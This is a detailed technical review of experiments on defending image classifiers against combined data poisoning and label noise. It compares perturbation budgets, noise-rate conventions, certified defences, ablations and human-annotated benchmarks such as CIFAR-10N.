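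Research on availability poisoning has continued to test perturbations by themselves. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its attack with 12 earlier ones under seven defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attack starts from clean samples and optimises the perturbation in both pixel values and colour so that it will survive those defences. ERAT trains against perturbations bounded in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds remain untested.

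## How the size of the corruption is measured and varied

Nearly every cell of the combined test uses a standard perturbation budget and a heavy noise rate, so the cells alone don't show how the defences perform under milder or stronger corruption. Zhang and colleagues test this with two sweeps on CIFAR-10. The first varies the attacker's perturbation budget with the label noise fixed, and the second varies the noise rate κ with the perturbations fixed. Both sweeps keep the share of perturbed images at 100%.

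### The two sweeps

The results appear as curves, without a table of values. According to the paper, ERAT has the highest accuracy and stays stable as the noise rate rises, while the other methods get worse. In the perturbation sweep, attacks in the ℓ∞ norm do more damage as their budget grows, but attacks in the ℓ2 norm disable the models even at small budgets.

Zhang and colleagues also use the sweeps to argue that their comparison is fair. DivideMix was designed for wrong labels on intact photographs, so perturbing every photograph puts it at a disadvantage. At the low end of the first sweep, the perturbations nearly vanish and DivideMix is back in its intended setting. The low end of the second sweep likewise suits adversarial training, which assumes correct labels. If ERAT still performs best at both ends, its lead cannot come only from corruption that the other methods were not designed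 to handle.

The reasoning is sound, but the low ends only approximate the original settings. The paper's examples of small corruption are a perturbation budget of 2/255, which is supposed to leave almost only label noise, and a value of 0.1, which is supposed to leave almost only perturbations. (The paper gives 0.1 the symbol for perturbation size, but the description fits only a noise rate of 10%.) A budget of 2/255 is still a quarter of the full 8/255, and a noise rate of 0.1 still leaves about 5,000 wrong labels in CIFAR-10 if the noise is symmetric. Running each defence with one corruption switched off entirely would test the original settings directly.

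Other numbers in the paper allow part of this check. Zhang and colleagues ran adversarial training without label noise against six of the seven attacks, using the norm that matches each attack. ERAT's accuracy with 60% symmetric label noise is 2.4 to 8.6 percentage points higher than adversarial training's in all six cases. Since removing the wrong labels should help ERAT, this supports the claim for the second sweep. The paper's tables have no comparable figures for label noise on unperturbed images, so the claim for the first sweep rests on the curves.

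UNICON beats ERAT on clean data but not in the heavily corrupted settings, so it must lose its lead at some level of corruption in between. The sweeps are poorly suited to finding that level because each varies one type of corruption while still applying the other. Someone with a mildly corrupted dataset, say with 5% wrong labels and a few perturbed images, would want to know that level.

The sweeps also cover only CIFAR-10, where ERAT's lead is clearest. On CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise, MSPL has a higher average than ERAT at the one noise rate tested. A sweep there would be more informative.

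### Equal-looking budgets in different norms

The usual CIFAR budgets, 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, allow very different amounts of change. If an attacker moves each of the d colour values in an image by the full ℓ∞ budget, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is

‖δ‖₂ = √(d · ε²) = √d · ε.

A 32 × 32 colour image from CIFAR-10 has d = 3,072 colour values, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. This is about three and a half times the 0.5 that the ℓ2 attacks may use. A 64 × 64 image from Tiny-ImageNet has four times as many colour values, so the same 8/255 allows twice the ℓ2 change, up to 3.48.

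An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 also allows some changes that the ℓ∞ budget forbids, so neither budget contains the other. Spread evenly over a CIFAR image, the ℓ2 budget changes each colour value by only about 2.3 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. But the attacker can concentrate it to move 254 of the 3,072 values by 8 steps each, or a single value by 127 steps, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget.

The conversion also casts doubt on describing the low end of the first sweep as "almost only label noise". A perturbation of 2/255 can have an ℓ2 norm of 0.43, close to the 0.5 at which UHP reduces UNICON to about 20% accuracy under symmetric label noise. An ℓ∞ attack at 2/255 might not do similar harm, though, because the attacker optimises a different perturbation.

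Matching the budgets first makes a comparison between norms fairer. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) does this for attacks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by setting the budget in each norm to correspond to the same ℓ2 budget. The largest possible ℓ2 change is then the same for every norm, so differences between the curves reflect the shape of the allowed perturbation and the defence's noise.

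### What a noise rate leaves out

Noise rates have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues define symmetric noise as a flip to another class with probability κ, so a rate of 0.6 makes about 60% of the labels wrong. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Helping Contrastive Learning* (2023) follows the same convention. In other work, experimenters select a share η of the labels and replace each with a random draw from all K classes, including the true one. *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (2022) gives the probability that a label stays correct in this case as

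1 − η + η/K.

If 60% of the labels (η = 0.6) are resampled uniformly from all ten classes, a fraction 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the labels are still correct, so only 54% are wrong. On CIFAR-10, this leaves 23,000 correct labels, compared with 20,000 if every replaced label must differ from the original. The discrepancy shrinks as the number of classes grows. Resampling at 0.6 makes 59.4% of the labels wrong on CIFAR-100, a negligible difference from 60%, but only 30% wrong with two classes.

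At high rates, the difference can decide whether the task is possible. With a rate of 0.9 on CIFAR-10, flipping only to other classes gives a dog photograph each of the ten labels with probability 0.1, so the labels contain no information. Under resampling, the photograph keeps the label "dog" with probability 0.19 and gets each wrong label with probability 0.09, which a defence can learn from in principle. An accuracy well above 10% at "90% symmetric noise" is therefore a respectable result under resampling, but impossible without outside information when labels flip only to other classes.

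Both conventions have been used for years. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) describes them and cites earlier papers for each. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) calls them "symm-exc" (excluding the true class) and "symm-inc" (including it). The survey mistakenly gives the flip probability as η/(K − 1) for both; the inclusive version needs η/K for the probabilities to add up to 1. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) uses the inclusive version and mentions that the draw can return the correct label. Its rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would make 22.5%, 45% and 67.5% of the labels wrong on a ten-class dataset.

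Even the true share of wrong labels can be a poor summary of the corruption. In the instance-dependent example where one CIFAR-10 class has 27,634 labels, six of the other nine classes have between 1,937 and 2,256. If each class keeps about 2,000 of its own 5,000 labels, as the noise rate of 0.6 implies on average, the large class contains roughly 25,600 wrong labels, about 85% of all the wrong labels in the dataset, and the labels in those six classes are nearly all correct. Under symmetric noise at the same rate, every class would have about 2,000 right and 3,000 wrong labels. The instance-dependent case is much easier than the 60% rate suggests for a method that selects labels class by class, and harder for a method that ignores class sizes. ERAT's own results are consistent with this. Without its class rebalancing, its accuracy against L2C is 10.01% with instance-dependent noise and 84.44%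 with symmetric noise.

### The defence budget

ERAT isn't given the attacker's norm or the noise rate, but its default budgets equal those of the CIFAR attacks, so its defence budget is correct in every CIFAR cell. A defender might well have guessed these values, since they are standard in this literature, but a real attacker could use different ones.

Zhang and colleagues vary the two defence budgets together, from (1/255, 0.1) to (24/255, 0.8), and find that both too small and too large a budget hurt. The theory predicts the harm from too small a budget, because the guarantee for adversarial training requires a defence budget that covers the attack. Too large a budget probably hurts because large perturbations erase features the network needs.

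The two budgets grow together, the ℓ∞ budget 24-fold and the ℓ2 budget eightfold from the first pair to the last, so the experiment can't show which of them causes the loss. The paper lists eight pairs but only seven labels, which makes individual points on the curves hard to identify. It would also help to vary the attacker's budget above 8/255 with the defence held at its default, since leaving the default in place against a larger attack is the mistake a defender is most likely to make.

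Training a defence for the wrong norm can reduce accuracy more than training it for the wrong perturbation size. The table below gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ordinary adversarial training (AT) without label noise, and for ERAT with 60% symmetric noise. L2C and UP are ℓ∞ attacks, and the other four are ℓ2 attacks.

| Defence and its norm | L2C | UP | AP | UAP | UHP | URP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
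| AT, ℓ∞ | 78.63% | 75.26% | 10.01% | 31.04% | 21.16% | 59.62% |
| AT, ℓ2 | 41.12% | 13.27% | 77.20% | 77.91% | 81.05% | 78.90% |
| ERAT, ℓ∞ only | 80.97% | 70.46% | 88.18% | 57.52% | 50.75% | 88.56% |
| ERAT, ℓ2 only | 41.54% | 15.58% | 86.78% | 87.55% | 84.92% | 88.13% |
| ERAT, both | 85.04% | 82.31% | 85.84% | 83.99% | 83.44% | 86.44% |

The first two rows give the full results of the experiment that Zhang and colleagues use to justify training against both norms. The failures in the two rows may have different causes. The UP perturbation can be three and a half times as long as the budget of AT in the ℓ2 norm, so that budget may be too small. A run with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would test this. Size is a less convincing explanation for the failure of AT in the ℓ∞ norm against an ℓ2 attack, because an evenly spread ℓ2 perturbation would fit easily inside 8/255. Either the attacker is concentrating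 the change on some of the colour values, or something else went wrong in training.

For AP i​n particular, the second possibility deserves attention.

A network that gives the same answer to all 10,000 test images scores exactly 10%, so an accuracy of 10.01% may mean that the training run collapsed. ERAT trained only in the ℓ∞ norm reaches 88.18% against the same attack, despite the label noise. Using the wrong norm lowers accuracy more consistently under UAP and UHP, the optimised class-wise attacks, where ERAT falls to 57.52% and 50.75%.

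Covering both norms has a price in this table. Against all four ℓ2 attacks, ERAT does one to four points better if it trains in the ℓ2 norm alone. A defender who knows the norm should use it. (The paper has matching rows for instance-dependent noise, but two of the values for ERAT in the ℓ2 norm, 41.12% and 13.27%, are identical to those for AT without label noise and are probably a copying error.)

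### Certified accuracy

A sweep shows how a defence performs against the attacks that somebody tried. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the model's answer for a particular test image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and with such a proof. It never rises as the attacker's budget grows, and at each budget the accuracy under the worst possible attack is at least as high.

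Rose and Oprea give the attacker four separate budgets: the number of training examples altered, the change to each image, the change to each label, and the change to the test image. Their defence trains many networks (1,000 for CIFAR-10) and takes a vote among them. Each network is trained on its own random sample of k training examples, called a bag, usually with random noise added to the images and sometimes to the labels.

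Without added noise, the proof is simple. If the attacker has altered m of the n training examples, a bag drawn with replacement contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − m/n)^k. In the worst case, every network with such a bag switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up. The prediction is therefore safe if

p₁ − p₂ > 2 · (1 − (1 − m/n)^k),

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the two classes. Take bags of 200 on CIFAR-10 and a poisoned share of 0.05%, which is 25 images. About 9.5% of the bags then contain a poisoned image, and the leading class needs a margin of 19 percentage points. With more than about 170 poisoned images, even a unanimous vote is not enough. Smaller bags tolerate more poison, but the networks learn less from them.

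Adding noise to the images lets the proof take account of the perturbation size as well. For this, Rose and Oprea use f-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. The distributions here describe the randomised training sets that the clean data and the poisoned data produce. The simplest measure in the family, total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a bag contains s images that the attacker has moved by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the distance is at most

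2Φ( ε√s / (2σ) ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging this over the possible values of s gives a bound that replaces the term in brackets in the voting condition. In the example above, with ε = 0.5 and σ = 0.35, the bound is about 5.1% instead of 9.5%, and the required margin falls from 19 points to about 10.

This gain disappears quickly as ε grows. On MNIST with σ = 0.5, the certificate for ε = 2 is nearly the same as for unlimited changes, because the distance in the formula is already 0.95 for one poisoned image. More noise would reduce this distance but also make the images harder to recognise.

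In the CIFAR-10 test of joint changes, the attacker can move each chosen image by up to 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm and also replace its label. At a poisoned share of 0.05%, plain bagging has a certified accuracy of 14.7%. A model that always answers "dog" would have 10% at any budget, because poisoning can't change its answer. Adding label noise improved on plain bagging only in the two-class tasks. Rose and Oprea attribute this to the label being the only supervision signal, since an image can still be recognisable after some noise but a changed label is wrong.

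RAB, an earlier method, adds noise to the whole training set without sampling. Against a backdoor attack with the same image budget, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 starts at 18.4% and falls to 0.0% at the next poisoned share tested. RAB has to cover the combined perturbation of all m poisoned images, which grows as ε√m, whereas a small bag usually contains few of them or none.

The gap between 14.7% and ERAT's 85% does not show that ERAT is the stronger defence. ERAT's figure is an average over attacks that Zhang and colleagues chose in advance, none of them designed to defeat ERAT. The certified 14.7% holds against every attack within a budget of 25 images, up to a small statistical error in counting the votes. But the combined test perturbs all 50,000 images, far more than the bagging certificate can cover.

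Certified curves can also put image and label corruption on a common scale. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) does this for a medical image classifier fine-tuned on possibly poisoned data. When only the images are corrupted, perturbations larger than 0.02 on roughly 500 examples per batch of 6,000 push the certified accuracy below the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. When only the labels are corrupted, it takes at least 600 examples. Past those points, the proof no longer guarantees that fine-tuning improved accuracy, although an attack that does this much damage may not exist.

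## Whether the rival defences in the combined test were given an equal chance

ERAT's lead in the combined test is evidence for its design only if Zhang and colleagues trained the rival defences about as well as their own. Their published numbers and the original DivideMix and UNICON papers allow several checks of this.

In some respects the rivals had an advantage. Adversarial training received the attacker's norm and MSPL the type of corruption, while ERAT received neither, although its defence budgets happened to match the CIFAR attacks. All the methods used the same 34-layer ResNet in the main experiments, so a larger network doesn't explain ERAT's lead. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with six other networks, from the small VGG11 to the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and report that ERAT was effective on all of them.

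The choice of rivals is less fair. Five of the seven defend against only one kind of corruption, so it is unsurprising that they struggle with two. The test also lacks an obvious rival, adversarial training combined with an existing label filter such as UNICON's. ERAT's ablations, which retrain the network with one part of the method removed or replaced, partly fill this gap.

### ERAT with parts removed

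The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over the seven image perturbations, calculated from the individual results, with MSPL for comparison.

| Version | Instance-dependent, 60% | Symmetric, 60% | Asymmetric, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ERAT | 84.2% | 84.7% | 86.0% |
| Both perturbation searches on every image | 80.0% | 84.7% | 86.9% |
| Cross-entropy as the score for labels | 72.5% | 77.6% | 76.7% |
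| No strong augmentation | 71.9% | 70.9% | 76.1% |
| No class rebalancing | 10.5% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| No label selection | 17.7% | 51.0% | 68.9% |
| No adversarial training | 37.9% | 40.6% | 43.5% |
| MSPL | 76.1% | 79.3% | 81.3% |

The version of ERAT that uses cross-entropy as its score is the closest to a combination of existing parts: adversarial training, selection of low-loss labels, class balancing and semi-supervised learning. It averages 75.6% over all 21 cells, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training, the best of the single-purpose defences. Most of ERAT's advantage over those defences therefore comes from combining the parts. ERAT's own score adds another nine points. One reason may be that this score cannot exceed 2, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few very large losses can raise the average used as the cut-off and let more wrong labels through.

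Without adversarial training, ERAT is a label-noise method much like UNICON and does about as badly, averaging 40.6% against UNICON's 42.6%. UNICON is ahead in 18 of the 21 cells. The comparison is good evidence that UNICON was working properly on CIFAR-10 and failed because it has no defence against perturbed images. In the other three cells, which use URP (random class-wise noise), ERAT without adversarial training reaches 81% to 85% and UNICON only 39% to 41%. It is hard to see why two similar methods differ so much there.

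### Strong augmentation

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images. ERAT's weak augmentation flips images and erases random patches. Its strong augmentation uses AutoAugment, a set of heavier changes that other researchers developed. Any of the rival defences could in principle use AutoAugment too.

Without strong augmentation, ERAT's average under instance-dependent noise falls from 84.2% to 71.9%, below MSPL's 76.1%. MSPL also overtakes ERAT under symmetric and asymmetric noise. ERAT beats MSPL in 18 of the 21 CIFAR-10 cells with the augmentation, but in only 6 without it.

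Zhang and colleagues describe the augmentation for ERAT but don't state what the rivals used. Some of them probably had something similar. Karim, Rizve and colleagues (2022) include AutoAugment in the standard recipe for UNICON and use the strongly altered images for every update of the network's weights. The only hint that MSPL used AutoAugment is that it appears in the reference list of *Multi-head Siamese Prototype Learning against both Data and Label Corruption*.

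If MSPL used AutoAugment, its comparison with the full ERAT is fair, and a comparison with the reduced version would be unfair to ERAT. If it didn't, the augmentation alone could account for ERAT's lead over MSPL on CIFAR-10. One sentence in the paper would have settled this. *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows how to handle such a problem. It gives all its methods similar augmentation, and for a comparison with a method that had used no random cropping or flipping, it removes both from its own method.

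### DivideMix and UNICON on clean data

A simple way to check a baseline is to compare its score with the one in its original paper. The original papers on DivideMix and UNICON give results for noisy labels, and both methods should do at least as well when all the labels are correct. On CIFAR-100, however, they score lower in the combined test with correct labels than they did in the original papers with noisy ones. The original results below come from *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) and from Karim and colleagues.

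| CIFAR-100, unperturbed images | DivideMix | UNICON |
|---|---|---|
| Combined test, clean labels | 63.2% | 72.5% |
| Original paper, 20% symmetric noise | 77.3% | 78.9% |
| Original paper, 50% symmetric noise | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| Original paper, 80% symmetric noise | 60.2% | 63.9% |

In the combined test, DivideMix with perfect labels scores only three points higher than it did in its original paper with 80% noise. It also scores below ordinary training, which reaches 66.5% in the same test, whereas in the original paper it beat ordinary training by 15 points at 20% noise. The shortfall is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where DivideMix reaches 93.5% on clean data, compared with the 96.1% originally reported at 20% noise, and UNICON reaches 95.6%, compared with 96.0%.

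The choice of network can't easily explain the fourteen-point gap on CIFAR-100, because both original papers used an 18-layer ResNet, which is smaller than the one in the combined test. Reporting the best accuracy reached at any point in training doesn't explain it either, since DivideMix still averaged 76.9% over the last ten passes at 20% noise. DivideMix also averages the predictions of two networks at test time, and leaving this out would account for about two of the fourteen points.

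Training length is a better candidate. Li and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data, and Karim and colleagues for around 300. ERAT was trained for 100, and Zhang and colleagues give no separate figure for the rivals. If DivideMix was also stopped at 100 but kept its original schedule, it would have missed the tenfold drop in learning rate after 150 passes, when accuracy usually improves markedly.

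Ordinary training also looks weak in the combined test, which suggests a more innocent explanation. It reaches 66.5% on clean CIFAR-100, less than the 68.1% that Karim and colleagues list for ordinary training with 10% asymmetric noise. ERAT itself reaches only 69.9%. A short training run may therefore have lowered every method's accuracy on CIFAR-100, but it would most affect the methods designed for a long one.

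The clean Tiny-ImageNet results can't serve as a check. The figures for ordinary training (57.4%) and UNICON (63.1%) are identical to those in the paper by Karim and colleagues, who trained an 18-layer network for 350 passes and took the figure for ordinary training from earlier work. Zhang and colleagues probably copied both numbers instead of running the methods on their own network.

### What the instance-dependent noise tests

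The instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-10 is unusual in that about 95% of the mislabelled images from the other nine classes are assigned to a single class, which holds 27,634 of the 50,000 labels. In the usual order of CIFAR-10's classes, this is the bird class. In that case, a photograph of a dog is labelled "dog" with probability 0.40 and "bird" with probability about 0.57.

The most frequent label is wrong for nine of the ten classes. Asymmetric noise above 50% causes a similar problem, which Li and colleagues give as their reason for stopping at 40%. In the combined test, a network that learned the labels would classify nearly every test image as a bird and score about 10%. This happens to ERAT without class rebalancing, and its accuracy is between 9.87% and 12.20% against all seven attacks. With symmetric noise, removing the rebalancing lowers its accuracy by less than three points on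 average.

Rebalancing prevents ERAT from failing by assuming that the true classes are equal in size, which can no longer be learned from the labels. The assumption is correct for all three datasets in the combined test, but a collection of web images could easily have far more dogs than otters. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that the same assumption in UNICON can be restrictive when a dataset is extremely imbalanced. The combined test includes no such dataset, so it shows the assumption's benefit but not its drawbacks.

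The differences between methods in these cells therefore depend largely on whether a method treats each class separately. When the noise changes from symmetric to instance-dependent, ERAT loses less than half a point on average. MSPL and UNICON, which also select labels within each class, lose about three points, and adversarial training loses 43. The adversarial training result is weak evidence of how well that method resists perturbed images.

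The imbalance may come from how the noise was generated. In the recipe of Xia and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite, each true class has its own random weights for choosing wrong labels, so dogs and trucks should tend towards different mistakes, and nine classes would be very unlikely to all favour "bird". *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* uses a variant that draws one random vector per class and applies the same ten vectors to every image. If one vector happens to suit most images, a single class can collect most of the errors. The published class sizes look more like the result of shared weights, although only the code that made the labels could confirm this.

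The noise rate is also unusually high for this recipe, which Xia and colleagues tested only up to 50%. With the shared-vector variant at 60% noise, ordinary training of a 34-layer ResNet on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images reached 59.75% accuracy. In the combined test, by contrast, ERAT without rebalancing collapses, although it performs well against the same perturbations when the noise is symmetric. Two tests that use "60% instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-10" can evidently differ greatly in difficulty.

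### Chance variation and a wrong average

The combined test has only one result per cell, so only other work can indicate how much repeated runs would vary. *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* repeats each CIFAR experiment five times with freshly drawn noise. At 60% noise on CIFAR-10, the standard deviations of its eleven methods range from 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points, with a median of 2.2.

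Suppose single runs in the combined test vary by the median amount. The difference between two methods then has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.2, or about 3.2 points, and a gap must exceed about 6.3 points to amount to two standard deviations. ERAT leads its best rival by more than this in 22 of the 63 cells and trails by more in one. Only two of the 22 are on Tiny-ImageNet. The averages are more trustworthy than the cells. If the runs vary independently, the standard deviation of a difference averaged over 21 cells is only about 0.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for ERAT's average lead over MSPL of 3.2 to 6.5 points. (This calculation covers only chance. It can't correct for a difference in augmentation.)

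The ablations suggest that some runs went badly wrong. Searching for both kinds of perturbation on every image should help, or at worst make little difference. With symmetric noise, it raises accuracy against UAP and UHP by three to four points, but with instance-dependent noise, it lowers accuracy against the same two attacks by 19 and 17 points. Repeating those runs would show whether the drop is real.

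ERAT's average on Tiny-ImageNet with symmetric noise is 49.41% in the text but 38.25% when calculated from the table. The mistake is probably in the text, because a single misprint in the table could explain the difference only if the correct entry were above 100%. The mistake doesn't seem to have affected the headline gain of 10.7% on this dataset. The relative gain over MSPL is about 9.7% when calculated from the table, and would be about 21% with the average in the text.

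### Training time

Running only one of ERAT's two perturbation searches at a time cuts its training time on CIFAR-10 from 28.1 hours to 17.8. This shortcut causes no clear loss of accuracy, as the average over the 21 cells is 85.0% with it and 83.9% without it.

Zhang and colleagues give no training times for the rivals. Li and colleagues report that DivideMix took 5.2 hours on one Nvidia V100 processor to make 300 passes with the smaller network, so it could have completed that training three times in 17.8 hours. Each pass took about one minute, compared with nearly eleven for ERAT. The networks differ and the hardware may too, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but giving two such methods the same number of passes clearly doesn't give them the same amount of computation.

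### Which conclusions survive

The finding that label-noise defences fail on perturbed images stands. UNICON was adequately trained on CIFAR-10 and still failed, and ERAT fails in the same way without adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 the rivals were probably undertrained, but the gaps are too wide for this to matter much. Adding the missing 14 points to DivideMix's average would bring it to about 29%, compared with 54.9% for ERAT. DivideMix's exact accuracies on CIFAR-100 are too unreliable to rank it against other label-noise methods.

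The case for combining adversarial training with label selection is at least as strong, because it comes from comparing versions of ERAT with each other, so an undertrained rival can't distort the result. It also doesn't depend on the odd instance-dependent noise, since removing either part badly hurts performance under symmetric and asymmetric noise too.

ERAT's superiority over MSPL is much less certain. It doesn't depend on the instance-dependent cells, since ERAT still has the highest accuracy in 33 of the other 42. But it may depend on augmentation, and checking this would require rerunning MSPL with AutoAugment and ERAT's training schedule. The CIFAR-10 results support the claim that noise that puts more than half the labels into one class is very harmful to methods that don't account for it, but not the broader claim that instance-dependent noise is the most harmful kind.

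## Label-noise tests: random flips, human annotators and degraded images

Formulas generate all the label noise in the combined test, which lets the experimenter set the noise rate and record which labels are wrong. But people make different mistakes from those the formulas produce. Other tests take their wrong labels from paid annotators, neural networks that classify damaged photographs, or an attacker who picks which labels to change. A method that does well on random flips can do badly on these other kinds of noise.

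### The part-dependent generator

The recipe of Xia and colleagues, which the combined test uses, first draws a flip rate q for each image around a target rate τ, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It then draws a table of weights for each true class y, with one column w_yj for every label j and all the entries from a standard normal distribution. For an image x of class y, each wrong label j gets the score s_j = x · w_yj. Finally, the recipe draws the recorded label from the probabilities

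P(j | x, y) = q · exp(s_j) / Σ_{k≠y} exp(s_k) for j ≠ y, and P(y | x, y) = 1 − q.

Suppose a dog photograph has q = 0.45, and its scores are 12 for "cat", 9 for "frog" and 5 for each of the other seven wrong labels. Its label then stays "dog" with probability 0.55, changes to "cat" with probability 0.43 and changes to "frog" with probability 0.02.

Real scores are usually much further apart than this. Their spread equals the length of the vector x. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values averaging about 0.5, that length is at least 28. Among nine scores with that spread, the highest leads the next by about 15 on average, which makes its label more than a million times as likely. In practice, each image therefore has only one possible wrong label. At τ = 0.4, about 16% of the images have a flip rate above 0.5, so their wrong label is more likely than the right one. This resembles asymmetric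 noise, except that the substitute class depends on random weights, so a dog can be relabelled as a ship as easily as a cat.

The name "part-dependent" describes the defence in the same paper. That defence splits each image into parts, gives each part its own table of flip probabilities, and mixes the tables in proportion to how much each part contributes to the image. The motivation is that people recognise objects by their parts. The generator doesn't use parts, so good results on its labels provide little evidence about whether human annotators' mistakes depend on an image's parts.

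### CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N

For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to relabel the CIFAR training images. This gave them real human mistakes alongside known correct labels. For CIFAR-10N, three different workers labelled each image, earning $0.03 per ten-image task plus a bonus for completing many tasks. The researchers rejected workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, but never checked answers against the true labels. For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image by choosing one of 20 groups and then a class within it, guided by an example picture of each class.

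| Label set | How the label was chosen | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | Majority of three workers | 9.03% |
| CIFAR-10N, random 1, 2 and 3 | One worker's answer | 17.23%, 18.12%, 17.64% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | A wrong answer if any worker gave one | 40.21% |
| CIFAR-100N, coarse | One worker's choice of group | 25.60% |
| CIFAR-100N, fine | One worker's choice of class | 40.20% |

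The CIFAR-10 "worst" set contains real human mistakes, but its 40% error rate is well above that of a single worker, which was about 18%. On CIFAR-100, single workers did mislabel 40% of the images.

The mistakes look like a mixture of asymmetric and symmetric noise. Each class is often confused with one or a few others, such as truck with automobile, and occasionally with the rest. Workers also preferred some labels to others. In CIFAR-100N, "man" appears at least 750 times and "streetcar" about 200 times, although each class has 500 images. For streetcars, shrews and pine trees, the most frequent label is wrong, so no defence could recover the correct label from these labels alone.

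The three answers per image allow a rough check on how strongly errors depend on the image. If every worker erred on 17.7% of images regardless of content, 1 − 0.823³ ≈ 44% of images would have at least one wrong answer. The actual share is 40%, so errors cluster only mildly on difficult images. All three workers agreed on the same wrong label for only about 0.5% of images. Careless workers may therefore account for many of the errors. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) allows for this by giving each annotator a separate function from images to label probabilities. Ordinary instance-dependent noise is the special case with a single annotator.

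### Rankings on human labels

Many defences depend on finding the wrong labels. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) tests this step separately. Each detection method gives every training example a suspicion score. If the dataset has *n* wrong labels, the test flags the *n* examples with the highest scores and measures the share of wrong labels that the method missed. The table shows results for a 9-layer network on CIFAR-10.

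| Suspicion score | Symmetric, 20% | Symmetric, 50% | Human, 9% | Human, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the end of training | 9.0% | 8.5% | 33.9% | 15.8% |
| Average loss over training | 7.5% | 6.0% | 26.3% | 17.2% |
| Clusters of loss curves (CTRL) | 8.2% | 11.9% | 44.5% | 38.1% |
| Average margin over training | 7.1% | 5.6% | 23.9% | 13.1% |
| Margin of the averaged predictions | 7.2% | 5.7% | 23.4% | 12.6% |

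The margin is the network's raw score for the strongest rival class minus its raw score for the recorded label. It works well for both kinds of noise, but the ranking of the measures below it differs between the two. Averaging the loss over training works better than using the final loss when the flips are random, but worse on the 40% human set. CTRL is slightly better than the final loss at 20% symmetric noise but misses more than twice as many errors on the 40% human set.

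Human errors are also harder to find in general. The best method misses 12.6% of them at a noise rate of 40%, but only 5.6% of random flips at 50%. (The 9% column is harder partly because the test flags so few examples. Random guessing would miss 91% there.)

A larger reversal appears in work on data pruning, which means training on only part of the data. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (Horváth, Sintorn and Singh, 2026) compares several ways of choosing a quarter of CIFAR-10 to keep. AUM keeps the examples where the recorded label had the widest lead over the other labels during training. The other two rules in the table below use three small networks, each ranking all the examples by loss. DR-IS keeps the examples whose ranks differ most between the networks. TRV takes each example's average rank ρ, scaled from 0 to 1, and keeps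 the examples with the largest ρ(1 − ρ), meaning those of medium difficulty.

The synthetic noise here consists of random wrong labels on the 40% of images with the largest gradient norm, meaning those that would change a trained network's weights the most. The human noise comes from the "worst" label set of CIFAR-10N.

| Rule for keeping a quarter of the data | Synthetic, 40% | Human, 40% |
|---|---|---|
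| Random choice | 65.3% | 62.3% |
| AUM | 76.8% | 76.9% |
| DR-IS | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| TRV | 80.3% | 66.8% |

TRV is the best of the three rules with synthetic noise but the worst with human noise. In the quarter of the examples it keeps, 19% of the labels are wrong with synthetic noise and 34% with human noise. This is probably because a consistent human confusion is easier to learn than a random label, so many human errors end up at medium difficulty, the range TRV treats as useful. The errors' consistency is even clearer with EL2N, an older rule that keeps the examples whose labels are furthest from a network's predictions. On the human set, 92% of the labels it keeps are wrong, and the resulting network reaches 5.4% accuracy, which is worse than guessing because the network has learned the annotators' confusions.

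### Wrong labels from damaged photographs

The mistakes in CIFAR-10N are real, but an experimenter cannot increase one cause of error while holding the others fixed. CILN, a June 2026 benchmark by Islam and colleagues, makes this possible. It damages each photograph in one of 15 ways, such as blur, fog, low contrast or Gaussian noise (random speckle), at severity 1, 3 or 5 on an established scale. Four trained networks of different designs classify the damaged photograph, and one network's prediction, picked at random for each image, becomes the training label. This gives 45 versions of CIFAR-10, each with 22,500 images and between 8.3% and 75.0% wrong labels.

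A defence can then train on these labels with either the original or the damaged photographs. Islam and colleagues compare this with an earlier benchmark, PL-IDN, whose labels come from weak networks that classified undamaged photographs. The table shows accuracy on clean test images, averaged over three runs, after training on the original photographs.

| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
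|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak networks | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Frost, severity 1 | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Weak networks | 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| Snow, severity 3 | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
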